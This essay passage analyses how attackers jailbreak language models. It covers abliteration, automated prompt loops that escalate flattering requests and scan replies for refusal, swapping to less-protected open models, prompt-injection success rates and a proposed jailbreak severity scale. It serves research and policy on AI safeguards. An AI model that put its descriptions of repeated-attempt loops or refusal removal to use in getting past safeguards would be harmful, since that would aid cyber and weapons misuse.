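Edits can also change behaviour unrelated to refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave ordinary and abliterated models the same series of bets. The ordinary models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so the edit had no refusals to remove. The abliterated Gemma model bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the Qwen model 7.4 points more often. One model became less confident and the other more confident. No version of either model showed any skill at the task, so these side effects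 were not a loss of skill.

Jailbreaks can lower the quality of a model's answers, and this counts more against automated methods than against hand-written prompts. Automated loops stop when a judge rates an answer as compliant, so their success rates include answers that would fail in use. A person who types a request and reads the reply notices at once if the code doesn't run. Hand-written pretexts evidently still produce answers good enough for crime, as CyberXero's break-ins show.

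### Automation happens, but nobody sees it

Prompts written by an automated loop read like a person's, so attackers might be automating widely without providers recognising it in their logs. Such automation would take little work. SpecterOps' *This One Weird Trick* (2025) describes two programs that a security-testing consultant wrote in a couple of days. One assembles fragments of plain English into roughly 150,000 prompts that flatter the model and escalate step by step. The other sends a target model five of these in succession and scans the replies for words that suggest refusal or compliance. The consultant gives no success rates, but a provider that looked at any one of the conversations would see a polite, curious user.

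This explanation can't cover suffixes, which are easy to spot in a message. If it is right about loops, they should still leave traces outside the wording of messages, such as code on an attacker's computer or requests for help on a forum. Talos had some attackers' scripts as well as their logs, and SOCRadar had CyberXero's working directory, but neither company reported a program that rewrote jailbreaks. The published accounts of forum tools name many hacking programs but none of the research loops.

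Crucible is also evidence against hidden automation, because its players had no reason to hide their methods and its logs recorded timing as well as text. Hidden automation is still plausible among careful, well-funded groups, whose machines nobody has recovered. It is much less plausible among ordinary criminals, who leave plenty of other evidence.

### Two views of what comes next

One view is that hand-written prompts will soon stop working, at least on the best models. Anthropic's account of its Fable 5 classifiers supports this. The classifiers are meant to block penetration testing, exploit development and bug-bounty work for everyone, until Anthropic has a better way to limit such work to people it can trust. Attackers would then gain nothing by claiming to be running an authorised test or taking part in a hacking contest, their favourite pretexts in 2025 and 2026, because a genuine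 tester would get the same refusal.

Measured jailbreak success rates have also become low. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons, which in November 2026 was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Low rates make repeated attempts more valuable. If attempts were independent, someone who tried five times on Astra would have about a 7% chance of success, while a program that tried 200 times would have about a 94% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are harder than others, but according to iAfrica's account of the tracker, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse do weaken under sustained pressure. Meanwhile, building an automated loop takes less and less work. Hagendorff and colleagues needed only one written instruction to have a reasoning model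 try to jailbreak another model.

The rival view is that attackers will keep avoiding safeguards by using less protected models. Jailbreaking the best defended of four leading models costs a hundred times as much as jailbreaking the worst defended, so attackers can easily switch. They can also use open models that don't refuse requests. The Fable 5 affair also supports this view. Techzine reports that less capable models, including the open model Kimi K2.7, found the same security flaws when given the prompt, so an attacker had little to gain from jailbreaking Fable.

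Developers of open models could make substitution less attractive, but the research that Young reviews gives mixed results. One defence plants decoys that mislead the search for a refusal direction, and it cut the success rate of an attack with Heretic on a Llama model from 88.7% to 18%. Another lets the attacker remove the refusals but makes most answers to hazardous requests false, which a novice might not notice. However, a simple attack that tried 96 variations still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on models with defences against harmful retraining. These defences do not affect models that people have already downloaded.

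Substitution is the better-supported explanation for ordinary crime. Phishing messages and common malware don't need the newest model, and Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, though separate classifiers may. Attackers have more reason to automate jailbreaking when no substitute exists, for instance when they want vulnerabilities that only the leading models can find.

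Prompt injection is another such place, because an attacker who wants to hijack a company's assistant can't swap its model for a weaker one. According to iAfrica, 15 attacks were enough to compromise Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time. A person with a few published injections would do well against the Nvidia model, while an attacker facing Gemini would have good reason to let a program keep trying.

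### How a severity scale treats ease and repetition

Developers and outside testers have lacked a common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity and set their own timetable for repairs. He leads FAR.AI, so he has both experience of this and an interest in it. In November 2026, the press reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, had proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks. The Forum is taking comments on this first version until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

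Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains the four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain measures what the jailbreak lets an attacker do that they otherwise could not. Capability scope measures how many kinds of attack it opens up. Ease of deployment is 0 if an expert has to steer the model throughout, and 3 if a novice can launch an automated attack with little effort. Ease of discovery is 0 if finding the jailbreak takes a lot of paid computing, privileged access or special equipment, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

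By these definitions, a new suffix from a long search would score close to 0 for discovery, while a prompt on a public forum would score 3. The suffix would also score 3 once somebody published it, so a long search counts as a barrier only for the person who runs it.

Capability gain counts for more than the other scores, and it takes into account the substitutes attackers already have. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer scores 0, however easy it is. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an attack that floods a website with traffic, which criminals can already buy. If Kimi K2.7 did find the same flaws, the prompt that took Fable 5 off the market for three weeks would also have scored 0 for gain.

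Repeatability has no score of its own. Kumari, in *Explained*, places it under ease of discovery, meaning how easily others can find and reproduce a technique. In an earlier draft scale that Anthropic published in July, the discoverability score covers obtaining the recipe, and the weaponisation score covers the effort of turning it into a working attack. The draft also gives a lower score for capability gain if only some of the outputs work and an expert has to pick them out.

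Neither press account of the Forum's scale gives a jailbreak's success rate per attempt. A technique that works once in 70 attempts is nearly useless to a person typing into a chat window, but a program could make 70 attempts in a few minutes.
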